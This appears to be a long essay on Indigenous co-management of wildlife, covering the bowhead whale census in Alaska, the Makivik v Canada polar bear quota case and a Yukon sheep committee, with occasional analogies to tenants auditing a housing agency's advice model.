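The low figure for 2019 shows how much the estimate still depends on the corrections. Nobody ran hydrophones that spring, so *Bering-Chukchi-Beaufort Seas bowhead whale (Balaena mysticetus) abundance estimate* (Givens, George and colleagues, 2021) had to take its correction for distant whales from earlier years. The researchers did not interpret the result as a decline, because the ice was highly unusual, closed leads kept observers from working in the early weeks, and hunters' motorboats probably disturbed the whales near the perch. *Correcting the 2019 survey abundance of Bering-Chukchi-Beaufort Seas bowhead whales* (Givens, George and colleagues, 2023) provides an adjustment for the boats. The aerial survey of the same year supports the researchers'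 interpretation, which might otherwise look like special pleading by people who want a high number.

The aerial survey's figure of 17,175 is the latest completed estimate. It exceeds the 9,000 to 14,000 bowheads that probably lived in these seas before commercial whaling (Towers, Pilkington and colleagues, *A bowhead whale in the eastern North Pacific*, 2022). In spring 2025, observers at Utqiaġvik counted more whales than in any earlier census, over 1,000 more than in 1993 or 2011. John Citta, the biologist in charge, guessed that the final figure might be 20,000 or more (KTOO, *Scientists and Inupiaq hunters count bowhead whales*, 2025). Cornell University still had to analyse the recordings from nine hydrophones. The census team planned to produce a preliminary estimate in autumn 2026 and submit to the IWC in 2027 (North Slope Borough Department of Wildlife Management, *The Towline*, 2025).

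Citta also told KTOO that thinning ice is making the perch more dangerous each year and that aircraft may have to replace it. Whaling captains have taught census crews how to stay safe on the ice and let them use their trails. A count from the air would need less of that help, so hunters may have to take part in the research by planning and paying for it instead. In 2025 the borough and NOAA shared the planning, staffing and funding of the aerial survey, according to NOAA Fisheries' *International Survey Counts Bowhead and Beluga Whales in the Beaufort Sea* (2026).

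### Who controls the hunt

The IWC, NOAA and the whalers share control over the hunt. The IWC sets the outer limits, which for 2026 to 2031 are 67 strikes a year and 336 landed whales in total. Hunters can also carry forward some unused strikes from earlier periods. Alaskan villages share these limits with Indigenous hunters in Russia. With carried-over strikes, the strike limit for 2026 is 100, and Alaska's share is 93, according to the Federal Register's *Whaling Provisions; Aboriginal Subsistence Whaling Quotas* (2026).

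Within the IWC's limits, NOAA and the AEWC negotiate the number of strikes each year under an agreement dating from 1981. Under the version in NOAA's *Cooperative Agreement* (2019), which ran until March 2026, a senior NOAA official could revise the number after public comment and in consultation with the AEWC. The AEWC alone then divides the strikes among the whaling villages (now 11). On Sen and Nielsen's scale, the villages' shares are therefore at the informative step and the annual number is roughly at the cooperative step. Member governments vote on the IWC's limits, so the whalers can only give their views on them.

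The AEWC also does most of the enforcement. It registers whaling captains, reports every strike to NOAA and collects penalties from captains who exceed the limit. The federal government agreed to use no other procedure against registered captains, even for violations of the Endangered Species Act. NOAA staff monitor the hunt, and NOAA can take over any duties the AEWC fails to carry out. NOAA must first give notice and let the whalers respond in public, unless waiting could irreparably harm the whales.

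If the two sides disagree about how many whales a crew struck, or about the penalty, they consult, and then an administrative law judge decides. Either side can appeal to the head of NOAA, who is not neutral because NOAA is one of the two sides. Washington's salmon plan, by contrast, uses a chair from a jointly chosen group. The 2019 agreement also has no rule for resolving a deadlock in the annual negotiation over strikes.

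NOAA handed the census to the AEWC in 1981, and the North Slope Borough, the region's local government, took it over in 1982. The borough, the AEWC, NOAA and the oil company BP have all helped pay for it. Most of the borough's tax income comes from the oil industry around Prudhoe Bay, so it could afford biologists and hydrophones that few communities of its size could. The 2025 census used money from NOAA and a programme for the National Petroleum Reserve in Alaska. NOAA funds the AEWC only "as available", and the agreement does not commit NOAA to any amount.

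### Fewer lost whales

The whalers changed how they hunted as well as how the whales were counted. One argument against them was that they lost many of the whales they struck, some of which would have died of their wounds. In spring 1977, crews struck 108 whales and lost 82, about three-quarters. In spring 1978, they struck 15 and lost 5, or one-third.

NOAA gave part of the credit to an AEWC rule. Before 1978, a crew could fire at a whale with a shoulder gun alone. The rule required crews to attach a line and float to their harpoons, and allowed the shoulder gun only together with a harpoon or on a whale that already had a line or float attached. The quota probably helped too, because it limited strikes as well as landings, so a village that lost a whale still used up a strike.

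The comparison makes the new rules look somewhat more effective than they were. Crews had lost between 10 and 35 whales each spring from 1973 to 1976, so 1977 was an exceptionally bad year. Fifteen strikes are also too few to give a reliable percentage. The numbers depended mostly on the whalers' reports. Federal agents could not understand the crews' radio traffic, which was almost always in the Eskimo language, and relied on local reporting officers and AEWC representatives to help reconstruct events afterwards. NOAA was still confident in the tally.

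### Were the whalers proved right?

People usually tell this story as a victory for traditional ecological knowledge. Craig George, who worked on the census for decades, told the Anchorage Daily News (2022) that "the local people deserve the credit for the bowhead program". Kate Stafford, who has worked on the past five censuses, told KTOO that the combined methods confirm what Native whalers have always known about how bowheads migrate.

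That reading is correct about whales under the ice, but it explains less about the first big revision. The biologists' index rose from 715 in 1977 to 1,795 in 1978 before they made any allowance for missed whales. In 1978 they watched for 87 percent of the survey period instead of 36 percent, from a perch about 12 metres high instead of 2 to 4, and at a spot where the lead was narrower. A government that had paid for a better count would have found many of the additional whales without listening to Brower.

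The 1978 research produced some evidence against the whalers' account. Aircraft flew 1,230 miles over offshore areas and found no bowheads, while similar flights over the leads near shore found 161. This was a weak test, because observers in aircraft could not see through ice and the leads stayed open for most of that spring. But if the research had ended in 1978, the official view would have been that nearly all the whales passed within sight of the camps.

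The whalers lost a smaller dispute in May 1978, when crews from Barrow kept hunting after reaching their quota. Some local leaders argued that two of the whales were "ingutuks", small, fat whales they regarded as a separate kind. The US representative to the IWC flew to Barrow, accepted that there was "an honest dispute as to fact", and told the crews that every whale in the herd would count as a bowhead. A chromosome count from one of the supposed ingutuks matched the usual number for bowheads.

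Brower's claim was unusually easy to check. It was about the number of whales, and it implied that anyone who listened underwater would hear whales where observers could not see them. The whole population passed one headland every spring, so the two sides could repeat the test and improve it. They also agreed that a larger population could support a larger hunt. More research may not help where people disagree about what a count means, and it has not settled the argument over polar bears in Hudson Bay.

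In joint fact-finding, the disputing parties design and carry out the measurement together so that both accept the result. The whalers and NOAA only partly did this in 1978, when NOAA designed the main survey and the AEWC ran its own counting camp. After 1982, the borough, whose government is elected largely by whaling communities, ran the count that determined how much they could hunt. Its account of the census lists maintaining the quota as one of the main goals. An outsider could fairly worry about that. As safeguards, university statisticians and acoustics experts work on the estimates, the IWC's Scientific Committee reviews them, and NOAA takes part in a separate aerial count.

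Tenants could use the same method to check the housing agency's eviction service. Suppose the agency measures wrong answers by counting complaints and reports 40 in a year. Tenants might object that most people who get bad advice never find out. The two sides could draw a random sample of conversations and have reviewers chosen by each side mark the wrong answers separately, much as the two camps did on the ice. If only one wrong answer in ten had led to a complaint, the 40 complaints would mean about 400 wrong answers. A wrong answer could be harder to define than a bowhead, so the tenants and the agency would have to agree on a definition beforehand. The tenants would also need access to the conversations and money for reviewers.

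### Politics and the arrangement's critics

Politics, rather than research, ended the ban. The IWC lifted it at a special meeting in December 1977, more than four months before the new census began, and allowed the villages to land 12 whales or strike 18 in 1978, whichever came first. The US representative had at first been unwilling to object to the ban, because the United States was campaigning against whaling. According to Åman, pressure from the AEWC changed that, and the American public also began to debate the ban. The IWC justified the small quota by the villages' subsistence and cultural needs, and the better count later helped to enlarge it.

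At the IWC's 1978 meeting, a Mr. Edwardsen, speaking for the North Slope Borough, became the first representative of an Indigenous whaling community to address the Commission. He said that the whalers had put about $300,000 into research and that the real danger to bowheads came from the petrochemical industry. The borough later studied the whales partly with money from that industry.

Åman criticizes how the story is usually told. In the years after the dispute, the villages had quotas far below their earlier catches, although they had been right about the count. The burden of proof also stayed with them. In 2018 Crawford Patkotak, the AEWC's vice-chair, told the IWC that the end of every quota period still brought a grave threat to food security, even though the whalers had met every demand. Åman argues that the Commission concentrates on preventing a future extinction and overlooks what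 communities lose now when they cannot hunt or pass on what they know. The article also mentions a "radical decline" in the whales reaching Alaska each year, which is hard to reconcile with more than forty years of counts, but the complaint about insecurity does not depend on it.

The IWC partly addressed Patkotak's complaint that year by agreeing to extend the limits every six years without a new vote, provided the Scientific Committee first advises that the limits will not harm the population and the hunts continue as before. The first extension under this process took effect in 2026. Automatic renewal does not apply if the United States or Russia requests a change in the limits on grounds of need, so villages that wanted more whales would have to go back to a vote.

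## Hudson Bay polar bears: a board's decision and a minister's power to change it

Hunters and government biologists in southern Hudson Bay disagreed about polar bears despite having the same survey. A wildlife board created by a treaty set a limit of 28 bears a year for Inuit and Cree hunters off Nunavik (northern Quebec). The federal environment minister cut it to 23. Makivik, which represents the Inuit of Nunavik, took the minister to court. In *Makivik v Canada*, Justice J.B. Laskin (2021), writing for the Federal Court of Appeal, held that the minister could change the board's number but had to give the board her real reasons.

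### The board and its procedure

The Nunavik Inuit Land Claims Agreement came into force in 2008. It is a modern treaty, the Canadian term for land claims agreements signed since 1975, and the constitution protects the rights it contains. It covers the offshore region around northern Quebec and Labrador. The wildlife board for this region has seven seats:

- Makivik fills three.
- Two federal ministers fill one each.
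- A minister of Nunavut, the neighbouring territory, fills one.
- A federal and a Nunavut minister together choose the chair from people the other members nominate.

Makivik and the governments therefore have three ordinary members each, and the ministers cannot simply install a chair of their own. Under the treaty, the board has "sole authority" to set the total allowable take, the number of animals that people may kill in a year. It also sets other hunting rules, such as which sex hunters may take. But the government keeps "ultimate responsibility" for wildlife. The treaty reconciles the two through a fixed procedure:

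1. The board sends the minister an initial decision, which stays confidential.
2. The minister accepts it, or rejects it and gives written reasons. She cannot change it at this stage.
3. The board reconsiders in light of those reasons and sends a final decision, which it may publish.
4. The minister accepts, rejects or varies the final decision, again with written reasons if she rejects or varies it.
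5. If she accepts or varies it, she puts the result into effect.

Both the board and the minister may restrict Inuit hunting for conservation only as far as necessary.

The power to vary in the fourth step settles a deadlock in the minister's favour and is considerably stronger than a veto. According to Makivik's lawyers, Nunavik Inuit had never had a legally enforceable limit on polar bears before this case. A minister with only a veto could have rejected the board's limit of 28, but that would have left no limit at all, so she would have had a reason to bargain. With a power to vary, she could set her own limit. On Sen and Nielsen's scale, the arrangement looks advisory while the minister agrees with the board. When she disagrees, it is close to consultative, except that she must explain herself twice.

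### Twenty-eight bears or twenty-three

Justice Favel (2019), who heard the case at trial, traced the dispute to 2010–11, when hunters killed far more bears than usual. Makivik and other groups responded in 2011 with a voluntary agreement on quotas. The board's chair complained that the agreement had bypassed the treaty process, and in January 2012 the federal minister formally asked the board to set limits for the three subpopulations that Nunavik Inuit hunt. A subpopulation is a fairly separate group of bears with its own area, and there are 19 in the world. The board began with southern Hudson Bay, where Nunavut Inuit and Cree also hunt.

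The board waited for an aerial survey and then held a three-day hearing in the village of Inukjuak in February 2014. More than a dozen parties made submissions, but the board found a public hearing a poor way to learn what hunters knew. It commissioned interviews with elders, hunters and local officials in three communities. The full report on the interviews wasn't ready until May 2018, so the board had to make its decision using a seven-page summary table.

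In July 2015 the board and a parallel Cree board set a limit of 28 bears a year, including at least one for the Cree of Eeyou Istchee, on the Quebec side of James Bay. The boards regarded 28 as the low end of past harvests and thought the bears had stayed fairly stable under that amount of hunting. They also set nine other hunting rules but declined to require hunters to take two males for every female. Nunavik hunters were already close to that ratio, according to harvest records, so the boards thought conservation didn't need a legal requirement.

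The federal deputy minister, acting for the minister during an election, rejected the decision that September. He called 28 "likely not sustainable", asked for a limit based on 4.5 percent of the population, and wanted the two-to-one ratio. He did not mention Inuit knowledge or the nine rules. In December the boards confirmed the 28 and kept the nine rules, since neither government had objected to them. They added that a fixed ratio went against Inuit values and tended to remove the fittest breeders.

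Federal officials told the board what they disliked about the nine rules only after this final decision. In October 2016 the minister, Catherine McKenna, set the limit at 23 bears, one of them for the Cree. She imposed the two-to-one ratio and rejected or changed four of the boards' rules. Bears killed in self-defence count towards the 23. Nunavut's environment minister made much the same changes.

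### The 4.5 percent rule

Canadian officials treat 4.5 percent of a subpopulation as the most that people can kill each year without causing a decline. The rule applies to all hunters together. The aerial survey of 2011–12 had produced an estimate of 943 bears:

maximum take = 0.045 × 943 ≈ 42 bears

To compare the two limits with the rule, one has to add the bears that other groups would take. In a second voluntary agreement, from 2014, Nunavut Inuit had accepted 20. Suppose that they took all 20 and that Cree hunters in Ontario took one:

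board: (28 + 20 + 1) ÷ 943 = 5.2 percent

minister: (23 + 20 + 1) ÷ 943 = 4.7 percent

The trial judge also put the minister's limit at 4.7 percent, slightly above the 4.5 percent rule. There was evidence that the minister would have kept to 4.5 percent without the Inuit knowledge, which would have lowered the limit by about two bears (0.2 percent of 943).

The five bears in dispute were about half a percent of the estimated population, much less than the uncertainty in the estimate. Northrup, Howe and colleagues, in *2021 Southern Hudson Bay polar bear subpopulation aerial survey*, give the 95 percent range for the 2011–12 survey as 658 to 1,350 bears. A combined take of 49 would have satisfied the 4.5 percent rule if there were at least 1,089 bears (49 ÷ 0.045). If there were only 658, it would have removed 7.4 percent of them each year. Better counting had helped settle the bowhead dispute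 in Alaska, but this survey was too imprecise to show which side's number was safe.

### The doubts nobody passed on

In September 2016, a month before the minister decided, her officials raised several doubts about the Inuit knowledge in a memo to her. The board's documents did not give the number of people interviewed or the area their observations covered, so the officials could not tell whether the hunters agreed with one another. They also thought past harvests were hard to establish, because until recently Quebec had no official reporting system. Finally, scientific studies had found that the bears' physical condition was worsening, but Inuit had not seen this. The officials treated this conflict as uncertainty that supported a cautious limit.

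These were fair questions, and the board, which had commissioned the interviews, could probably have answered the first in a letter. But nobody asked the board, and it and Makivik learned of the memo only when the government disclosed the minister's file after the lawsuit had begun.

The officials' treatment of conflicting evidence also favored lower hunting limits. If disagreement between hunters and scientists counts as uncertainty, and uncertainty calls for a lower limit, then Inuit knowledge can do little to raise the limit unless the scientists already agree with it.

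### What the court decided

Makivik first asked the Federal Court to cancel the minister's decision. After another aerial survey in 2016, it asked only for declarations, which are formal statements of what the law required. Favel found that the minister had acted unreasonably in changing the hunting rules without warning. But he refused to grant a declaration and dismissed the case because he wanted to leave the two sides room to work out their differences. Makivik, the board and the Grand Council of the Crees appealed.

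Laskin rejected the argument by the board and the Crees that a minister could override the board only when its decision was unreasonable. The treaty contains a limit of roughly this kind, but only for decisions about how many animals the Inuit need. The negotiators evidently knew how to restrict the minister and did not do so elsewhere. A minister may therefore replace the board's number with a different reasonable one, even if the board's was reasonable.

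Makivik next relied on the treaty's aim of a system that "integrates" Inuit approaches with scientific research. It took "integrates" to mean combining the two into a new whole, which is more demanding than considering both. Laskin compared what the board and the minister had done. Each had reviewed the survey, the other scientific data and the available Inuit knowledge, and had then made a judgement about all of it, so if the board's method was integration, the minister's was too.

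The judges also asked how to integrate two kinds of knowledge when they conflict. Makivik's lawyers answered that the question was difficult and the answer depended on the circumstances. The Crees' lawyers proposed giving each kind equal weight. The board's director of wildlife management had testified that the board handled conflicts case by case and had no guidelines. The government had no method either, and its officials had defaulted to caution. Laskin took the lack of an agreed method as a further reason not to fault the minister. Some anthropologists object to integration itself, an argument that matters more in the case of the Yukon's mountain sheep.

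Giving the scientists' and the hunters' evidence equal weight is hard in practice. The scientists had a population estimate with a range, and the hunters had observations of how many bears they met and how fat the bears were. Nobody can average the two without first agreeing on what each implies about the number of bears.

Makivik won on the question of reasons. The minister must give written reasons for rejecting an initial decision so that the board can reconsider in light of them, which only works if they are her actual reasons. When the board used its one chance to reconsider, it addressed the 4.5 percent rule, the sex ratio and the 2014 agreement. Nobody had told it that officials distrusted its study. The board cannot respond after the final decision, so the reasons given then serve to show the Inuit that the minister considered their rights and arguments, and to guard against arbitrary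 decisions.

Laskin found that the government had failed at both stages and breached the honour of the Crown, a constitutional principle that requires Canadian governments to deal honourably with Indigenous peoples. He reached the same conclusion about the nine hunting rules. But he refused to require the minister and the board to discuss concerns as they arose, because the treaty's negotiators had not agreed to any dialogue beyond the fixed steps.

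A similar duty would help the tenants in the housing example. Suppose a tenants' panel surveys its members and proposes new instructions for the agency's model. The agency refuses and cites legal risk, but its staff privately distrust the survey because they do not know how many tenants answered. The panel spends a month addressing the legal risk, and the agency refuses again. If the agency had stated its doubts about the survey in its first letter, the panel would have explained the survey or repeated it, though the agency would still have been free to refuse.

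The minister also won on three smaller points. She could be cautious when the facts were uncertain, consider the risk that other countries would ban trade in polar bear hides, and take account of the 2014 agreement, in which hunters' organisations had accepted a combined total of 45 bears. They had signed it "without prejudice" to the treaty process, and a Makivik vice-president testified to a sense of betrayal when officials used it against the board. Laskin interpreted the phrase to mean that everyone could argue for a different number later, but that the minister could still consider the agreement. Communities might reasonably become warier of temporary compromises as a result.

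The court declared that the Crown had failed to carry out the process "in accordance with the honour of the Crown". Laskin made the declaration formal mainly because it would add weight to the findings and because the parties still had to go through the same process for two more subpopulations. The declaration did not restore the 28, and the court awarded no legal costs. Makivvik (2021), as the organisation now spells its name, called the ruling an important victory but said it was still concerned about how governments use Inuit knowledge.

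The court in this case enforced a right to an honest explanation, but the minister kept control of the harvest limit. Washington's tribes, by contrast, have a binding right to a share of the fish.

### Were the hunters right about the bears?

York, Dowsley and colleagues (2016), in *Demographic and traditional knowledge perspectives on the current status*, examined how polar bears were doing in all 13 subpopulations in Canada or shared with it, a question the judges did not have to decide. For each subpopulation, they compared what Indigenous hunters reported with the results of a computer model.

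The model started from an estimated number of bears, then applied birth and survival rates and the recorded kills. York and colleagues ran it 5,000 times for each subpopulation, with each run covering 20 years, and took the share of runs that ended with fewer bears as the probability of decline. Most of the rates came from mark–recapture studies, in which biologists catch and mark bears and later count how many they find again. For the hunters' side, York and colleagues used interviews, workshops, earlier reports and the minutes of management meetings.

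The two sources agreed on eight subpopulations. In the other five the model pointed to a decline, while hunters reported stable or growing numbers. The disagreements followed a pattern:

| Area covered by the mark–recapture study | Hunters and model agreed | Hunters and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole range of the subpopulation | 8 | 1 |
| Part of the range | 0 | 4 |

If the five disagreements had fallen at random among the 13 subpopulations, the chance that they included all four of the partly surveyed ones would have been about 0.7 percent (5 in 715). York and colleagues did not try to explain the pattern, but one likely cause is that biologists cannot easily tell a bear that has left the study area from one that has died, which makes survival look too low.

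Southern Hudson Bay was one of the four. The model gave a 98 percent probability of decline there and projected a fall from 771 bears in 2005 to about 381 by 2013. The aerial survey of 2011–12 produced the estimate of 943, so the hunters were much closer than this model on the number of bears.

This is good evidence against partial surveys but weaker evidence that hunters are usually right. The four partly surveyed subpopulations differed from the others in other ways too. Federal, provincial or US agencies studied them without Indigenous hunters as regular members of the capture teams. Two of the four are in Hudson Bay, at or near the southern limit of the bears' range, where a shrinking ice season should harm them early. Mitchell Taylor, one of the study's co-authors, had led most of the surveys that it counted as complete.

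The method has a mixed record against later surveys. Canada's Polar Bear Technical Committee (2025) published a table of the latest estimates and trends. In Baffin Bay the model had projected about 611 bears by 2013, but a survey in 2012–13 estimated 2,826, which supports the hunters. In Kane Basin, the only place where both the hunters and the model had indicated a decline, a survey in 2013–14 found 357 bears, up from 164 in 1997. In Davis Strait, where both had indicated stable or growing numbers, scientists now think the population probably fell between 2007 and 2018, while Indigenous knowledge holders report an increase. Agreement between the hunters and the model therefore doesn't guarantee that either is correct.

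York and colleagues also concluded that Canada's polar bears were not in any climate crisis, and called their own message unconventional. The number of bears is only part of that question, because bears can lose condition for years before their numbers fall. Northrup and colleagues report that in southern Hudson Bay, the ice-free season lengthened by about three weeks between the 1990s and the 2010s, and biologists recorded thinner bears and signs of lower survival.

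### Three surveys, three different limits

Since 2011, governments have counted the southern Hudson Bay bears from the air every five years. They stopped catching and marking bears partly because Indigenous communities objected to the handling and drugging. The last column below applies the 4.5 percent rule to each estimate.

| Survey | Estimated bears | 95 percent range | Maximum take for all hunters |
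|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 943 | 658–1,350 | 42 |
| 2016 | 780 | 590–1,029 | 35 |
| 2021, same method | 1,003 | 773–1,302 | 45 |
| 2021, newer method | 1,119 | 860–1,454 | 50 |

Even the minister's combined total of 44 bears was too high under the 2016 estimate, but the board's total of 49 was acceptable under the 2021 estimate made with the newer method. The ranges of the estimates overlap so much that the population may have changed less than the estimates did. Northrup and colleagues think some bears had probably moved in from western Hudson Bay around the time of the 2021 survey. Longer-lasting ice and less hunting may also have helped the population grow. A limit that followed each new estimate would have risen and fallen partly because of chance and bears moving between areas.

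The governments and the hunters' organisations worked more closely after the 2016 survey. *Re-Assessment of the Southern Hudson Bay Polar Bear Subpopulation* (Dyck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2019) was a joint review of the evidence. Three of its nine authors represented Makivik, Nunavut Tunngavik (which represents the Inuit of Nunavut) and the Cree Nation Government. In February 2020, 57 people from communities, boards and governments met in Montreal to discuss it.

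The report on that meeting, in the Nunavut Wildlife Management Board's *Agenda* (2020), shows how much hunters and scientists still disagreed. A Cree representative described a hunter who had seen no bears on Charlton Island in 40 years and then saw 12 in one spring. The facilitator noted that more encounters could mean more bears, or bears spending more time on land and nearer to settlements. An Inuk hunter recalled that females usually had one cub in the 1980s and said they now had two or three, but the scientists reported smaller litters. Hunters and biologists could measure litter size together, and the participants asked for a part in planning, conducting and analysing surveys.

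Makivik argued at the meeting that no limit was necessary because traditional practices were enough to protect the bears. The hunters still objected to the fixed ratio of two males to one female. They accepted that people might take more males than females, but they worried about always removing the largest males. Young hunters also need experience to tell the sexes apart. Some also worried that dropping the ratio might hurt trade in hides.

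The Polar Bear Technical Committee has avoided the problem of combining scientific and Indigenous knowledge by reporting them separately. Its table has one column for the scientific trend and another for the Indigenous knowledge trend. Scientists may not use Indigenous knowledge to fill gaps in their column, and the Indigenous knowledge column reads "uncertain" if knowledge holders disagree. Readers can see a conflict that a single combined verdict would hide, but a minister who has to choose one number gets no method for choosing it.

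The process has also been slow. In April 2025, more than 13 years after the minister's request, the treaty region still had no quota for either of the other two subpopulations. In Quebec itself, hunters reported their kills voluntarily.

### A watchdog for modern treaties

The Makivik case took almost five years, from the first filing in November 2016 to the appeal judgment in September 2021. Few communities could afford such a long court case to check a minister's reasons. A bill to create an independent Commissioner for Modern Treaty Implementation became law in Canada on 19 November 2026, according to Nunatsiaq News' *Bill C-10 becomes law, creates modern treaty watchdog* (2026). Inuit and other treaty holders had asked for independent oversight for more than 20 years. An earlier version of the bill lapsed when Parliament dissolved in March 2025.

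The commissioner will serve for seven years, review and audit how federal departments carry out the country's 26 modern treaties, and report to Parliament. The government has committed $10.6 million over four years. A commissioner with these powers might have noticed that officials were withholding their doubts from a wildlife board, and could have reported it without waiting for a lawsuit. But the departments remain responsible for meeting the treaties' terms, and the commissioner's powers do not include changing a minister's decision. The commissioner will also answer to Parliament, although Ostrom's principles would suggest answering to the treaty holders. The government has said it will consult the treaty holders about whom to appoint.

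## Yukon mountain sheep: local knowledge heard but not used

In November 1995 the Kluane First Nation, an Indigenous community in Canada's Yukon territory, held a meeting in the village of Burwash Landing about the local mountain sheep, which its members believed were disappearing. The meeting led to the Ruby Range Sheep Steering Committee, which had a mandate to consider both science and traditional ecological knowledge. The anthropologist Paul Nadasdy, doing fieldwork in the village, took part in all the committee's meetings over nearly three years. In *Reevaluating the Co-Management Success Story* (2003), he reports that several government biologists regarded the committee as a model for the rest of the territory, while most of its Kluane members considered it a complete failure.

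The committee had less power than the board that set polar bear limits in Nunavik. It sent recommendations to the Yukon Fish and Wildlife Management Board, which then made its own to the territorial minister. The minister had to answer the board in writing but could reject its recommendations. The committee was therefore two stages away from the decision, and its role was consultative on Sen and Nielsen's scale.

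### What each side wanted

Dall sheep are white mountain sheep. Trophy hunters prize the rams for their large, curling horns. Outfitters charge visitors substantial sums for guided hunts, and the government earns licence and trophy fees. Kluane people hunt the same sheep for food. Nadasdy heard of a man who had risked prison to get sheep meat for his father's funeral feast.

Two First Nations, territorial biologists, federal officials, outfitters and two environmental groups had seats on the committee. The biologists and outfitters thought a few years of bad weather had caused a fairly small, temporary decline in the sheep population, perhaps made worse by wolves, coyotes, low-flying aircraft and all-terrain vehicles. They opposed any limits on hunting. The Kluane members said the sheep had been declining since the 1960s, mainly because of hunting by outfitters, and wanted a ban or at least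 a quota. Some elders found the talk of bad weather disrespectful because it implied that the sheep were too stupid to look after themselves in their own country.

Each side had some evidence. Biologists reported that almost all of Alaska's sheep populations had fallen by 40 to 70 percent, even where people hunted little or not at all, which counts against hunting as the main cause. But they first surveyed the Ruby Range in 1974 and had surveyed it regularly only since 1979, whereas some elders remembered the range in the 1920s.

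The outfitters also had political influence. There were only 20 in the Yukon, but they had an active association, and at least two former outfitters sat in the legislature in 1995, one of whom led the government.

### Whose numbers counted

The committee had to agree on a target for the sheep population and chose 1,314, the number biologists had counted in 1980 and the highest in any aerial survey. Kluane elders and hunters said the herd had once been much larger and had already been shrinking for years by 1980. The biologists refused to accept a higher target because they had no independent way to check this account.

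The committee also left out places where the hunters knew more than the biologists. Douglas Dickson, a Kluane hunter, described counting 600 sheep from one mountain near the White River in 1953, and 600 again twenty years later. By 1995 another hunter was struggling to find any there. This suggests a later decline than the one Kluane members described in the Ruby Range, so comparing the two areas would have been worthwhile. But the committee considered only land that both the government and the First Nations knew something about, which in practice meant the biologists' survey area.

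The biologists did accept one local count. In July 1996 their aerial survey found 147 fewer sheep than the year before, a drop of almost 26 percent. That autumn an outfitter's eight guides counted about 100 sheep in a zone where the helicopter crew had seen none. The biologists and the outfitter met and concluded that these sheep had been outside the survey area in July. They attributed the rest of the drop to late snow, which hides white sheep, and to the survey being a month later than usual.

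Nobody invited the Kluane members to that meeting, so they could not question a count by an outfitter who stood to lose money if hunting stopped. Nadasdy thinks this incident did the most to destroy their confidence in the committee. The biologists had accepted the outfitter's word but would not accept that of respected elders.

The outfitter's count was probably easier to accept partly because it was easier to compare with the biologists' own. The outfitter had counted in the same year and used the same map zones, whereas the elders' memories went back decades and covered different places for different hunters. The policy consequences probably mattered too, since the outfitter's count required no change and accepting the elders' account would have meant restricting the hunt.

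### What the committee recommended

Of the committee's 24 recommendations, 12 covered uncontentious matters such as predators, access and education, and six covered future research. One was about traditional knowledge, but it was worded so weakly that First Nation members thought the recommendation useless.

The other five dealt with hunting. They called for a voluntary limit of 2 percent of the sheep population a year. The outfitters got the whole 2 percent, although the limit looked like a compromise between a ban and no limit. The committee asked other Yukon residents to stop hunting sheep in the area and expected First Nation hunters, who said they had stopped several years earlier, not to start again.

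One outfitter promised to take no more than 12 sheep in 1997 and took 17. If 12 sheep were 2 percent of the population, there were about 600 sheep, and the outfitter took 2.8 percent of them. Six hundred is less than half the 1980 count, so if the two figures cover the same area, the biologists' own numbers are hard to reconcile with a small decline.

By spring 1998 the government had carried out one recommendation, a restriction on all-terrain vehicles in part of the range, which it had been considering before the committee existed. Most of the biologists had doubted from the start that the minister would limit hunting. Several were pleased that outfitters and Kluane people had at least met and talked politely. The Kluane members had wanted more sheep, but the sheep's situation had not changed in three years.

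### Old rams as teachers

Licensed hunters in the Yukon may shoot only "full-curl" rams, whose horns have grown through a complete circle. Rams can breed at about a year and a half but usually reach full curl between their eighth and ninth years, and most die between the ages of seven and ten. The rule therefore directs hunters to the oldest rams.

Kluane members objected that young rams learn from old ones how to mate, fight and survive. One compared shooting the old rams to killing all the elders in a village: the number of dead might be small, but the others would lose much of what they needed to know. The members wanted a quota instead, which would spread the kill over rams and ewes of all ages, according to Nadasdy, in *The Anti-politics of TEK* (2005). (TEK stands for traditional ecological knowledge.)

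In a simple population model, biologists calculate the size of next year's herd like this:

next year's sheep = this year's sheep + surviving lambs − other deaths

The number of lambs depends mostly on the number of ewes, since one ram can mate with many. Shooting an old ram therefore removes one sheep from the total, while shooting a ewe also removes the lambs she would have had. This is why biologists support a ban on hunting ewes. Nadasdy points out that the Kluane argument about rams also holds that the herd loses more than one animal when one is shot. But biologists can use birth rates to calculate the loss from a ewe's death, and they had no figure for what a ram teaches.

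Suppose, with invented numbers, that hunters shoot 12 old rams from a herd with 100 young rams, 90 of which would normally survive the year. If only 84 survive because they have fewer old rams to learn from, the hunt has reduced the herd by 18 sheep instead of 12. A model could include this effect, but someone would first have to measure young rams' survival rates in herds with many old rams and in herds with few.

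The committee did not ask for such a study. Its biologists searched the scientific literature and found no evidence against the full-curl rule, and the committee never seriously considered a quota. The lack of evidence means little if few researchers had ever looked for the effect.

Nadasdy thinks the biologists probably understood the argument. Several had worked with First Nation people for years. Scientists who study primates take social behaviour for granted, and others had made similar claims about elephants. He thinks the obstacle was professional. A biologist who supported a quota without scientific proof would have had no defence when the outfitters called it unscientific, and might have lost their job. This is plausible, but the biologists also didn't believe that the herd was in crisis.

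The housing agency's records could miss harm in a similar way. The agency might count each wrong answer from its model as one error. Tenants might reply that when the model wrongly advises someone to move out, that person tells the neighbours, who then leave without asking anyone about their own notices. The agency's log would still show one error. To measure the harm to neighbours, the agency would have to interview people who had never used the service.

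### How taking part can strengthen the agency

Nadasdy first set out his general argument in 1999 and developed it in the papers of 2003 and 2005. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials divide what local people know into topics that fit the agency's existing work.
2. Researchers reduce each topic to forms the agency can use, mainly numbers and lines on maps, and leave out the rest.
3. The agency decides which of the results to act on.
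4. Because local people took part, they find the decision harder to challenge, and the agency's control becomes more secure.

Nadasdy borrowed part of this from James Ferguson, an anthropologist who had studied aid projects in Lesotho. An aid worker once asked Ferguson how his country could help the people there. Ferguson suggested sanctions against apartheid, and the aid worker replied irritably that he had meant development. Similarly, one Kluane hunter on the sheep committee thought the government should hand control of the sheep to the First Nation. He told Nadasdy this several times but never raised it in a meeting, because he knew how officials would react.

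The committee's narrow remit supports the claim about dividing knowledge into topics. But every committee has to limit its subject, and if this one had tried to settle who should govern wildlife in the Yukon, it might never have discussed sheep.

The claim about reducing knowledge to usable forms fits the argument over rams well, because nobody could put a number on teaching. It does not explain the dispute over the target, where the elders' testimony was already about numbers and the biologists still set it aside. Nadasdy recognized this in 2003 and concluded that better methods of recording local knowledge would not have been enough. Biologists could act only on evidence that would convince politicians and withstand attacks from the outfitters.

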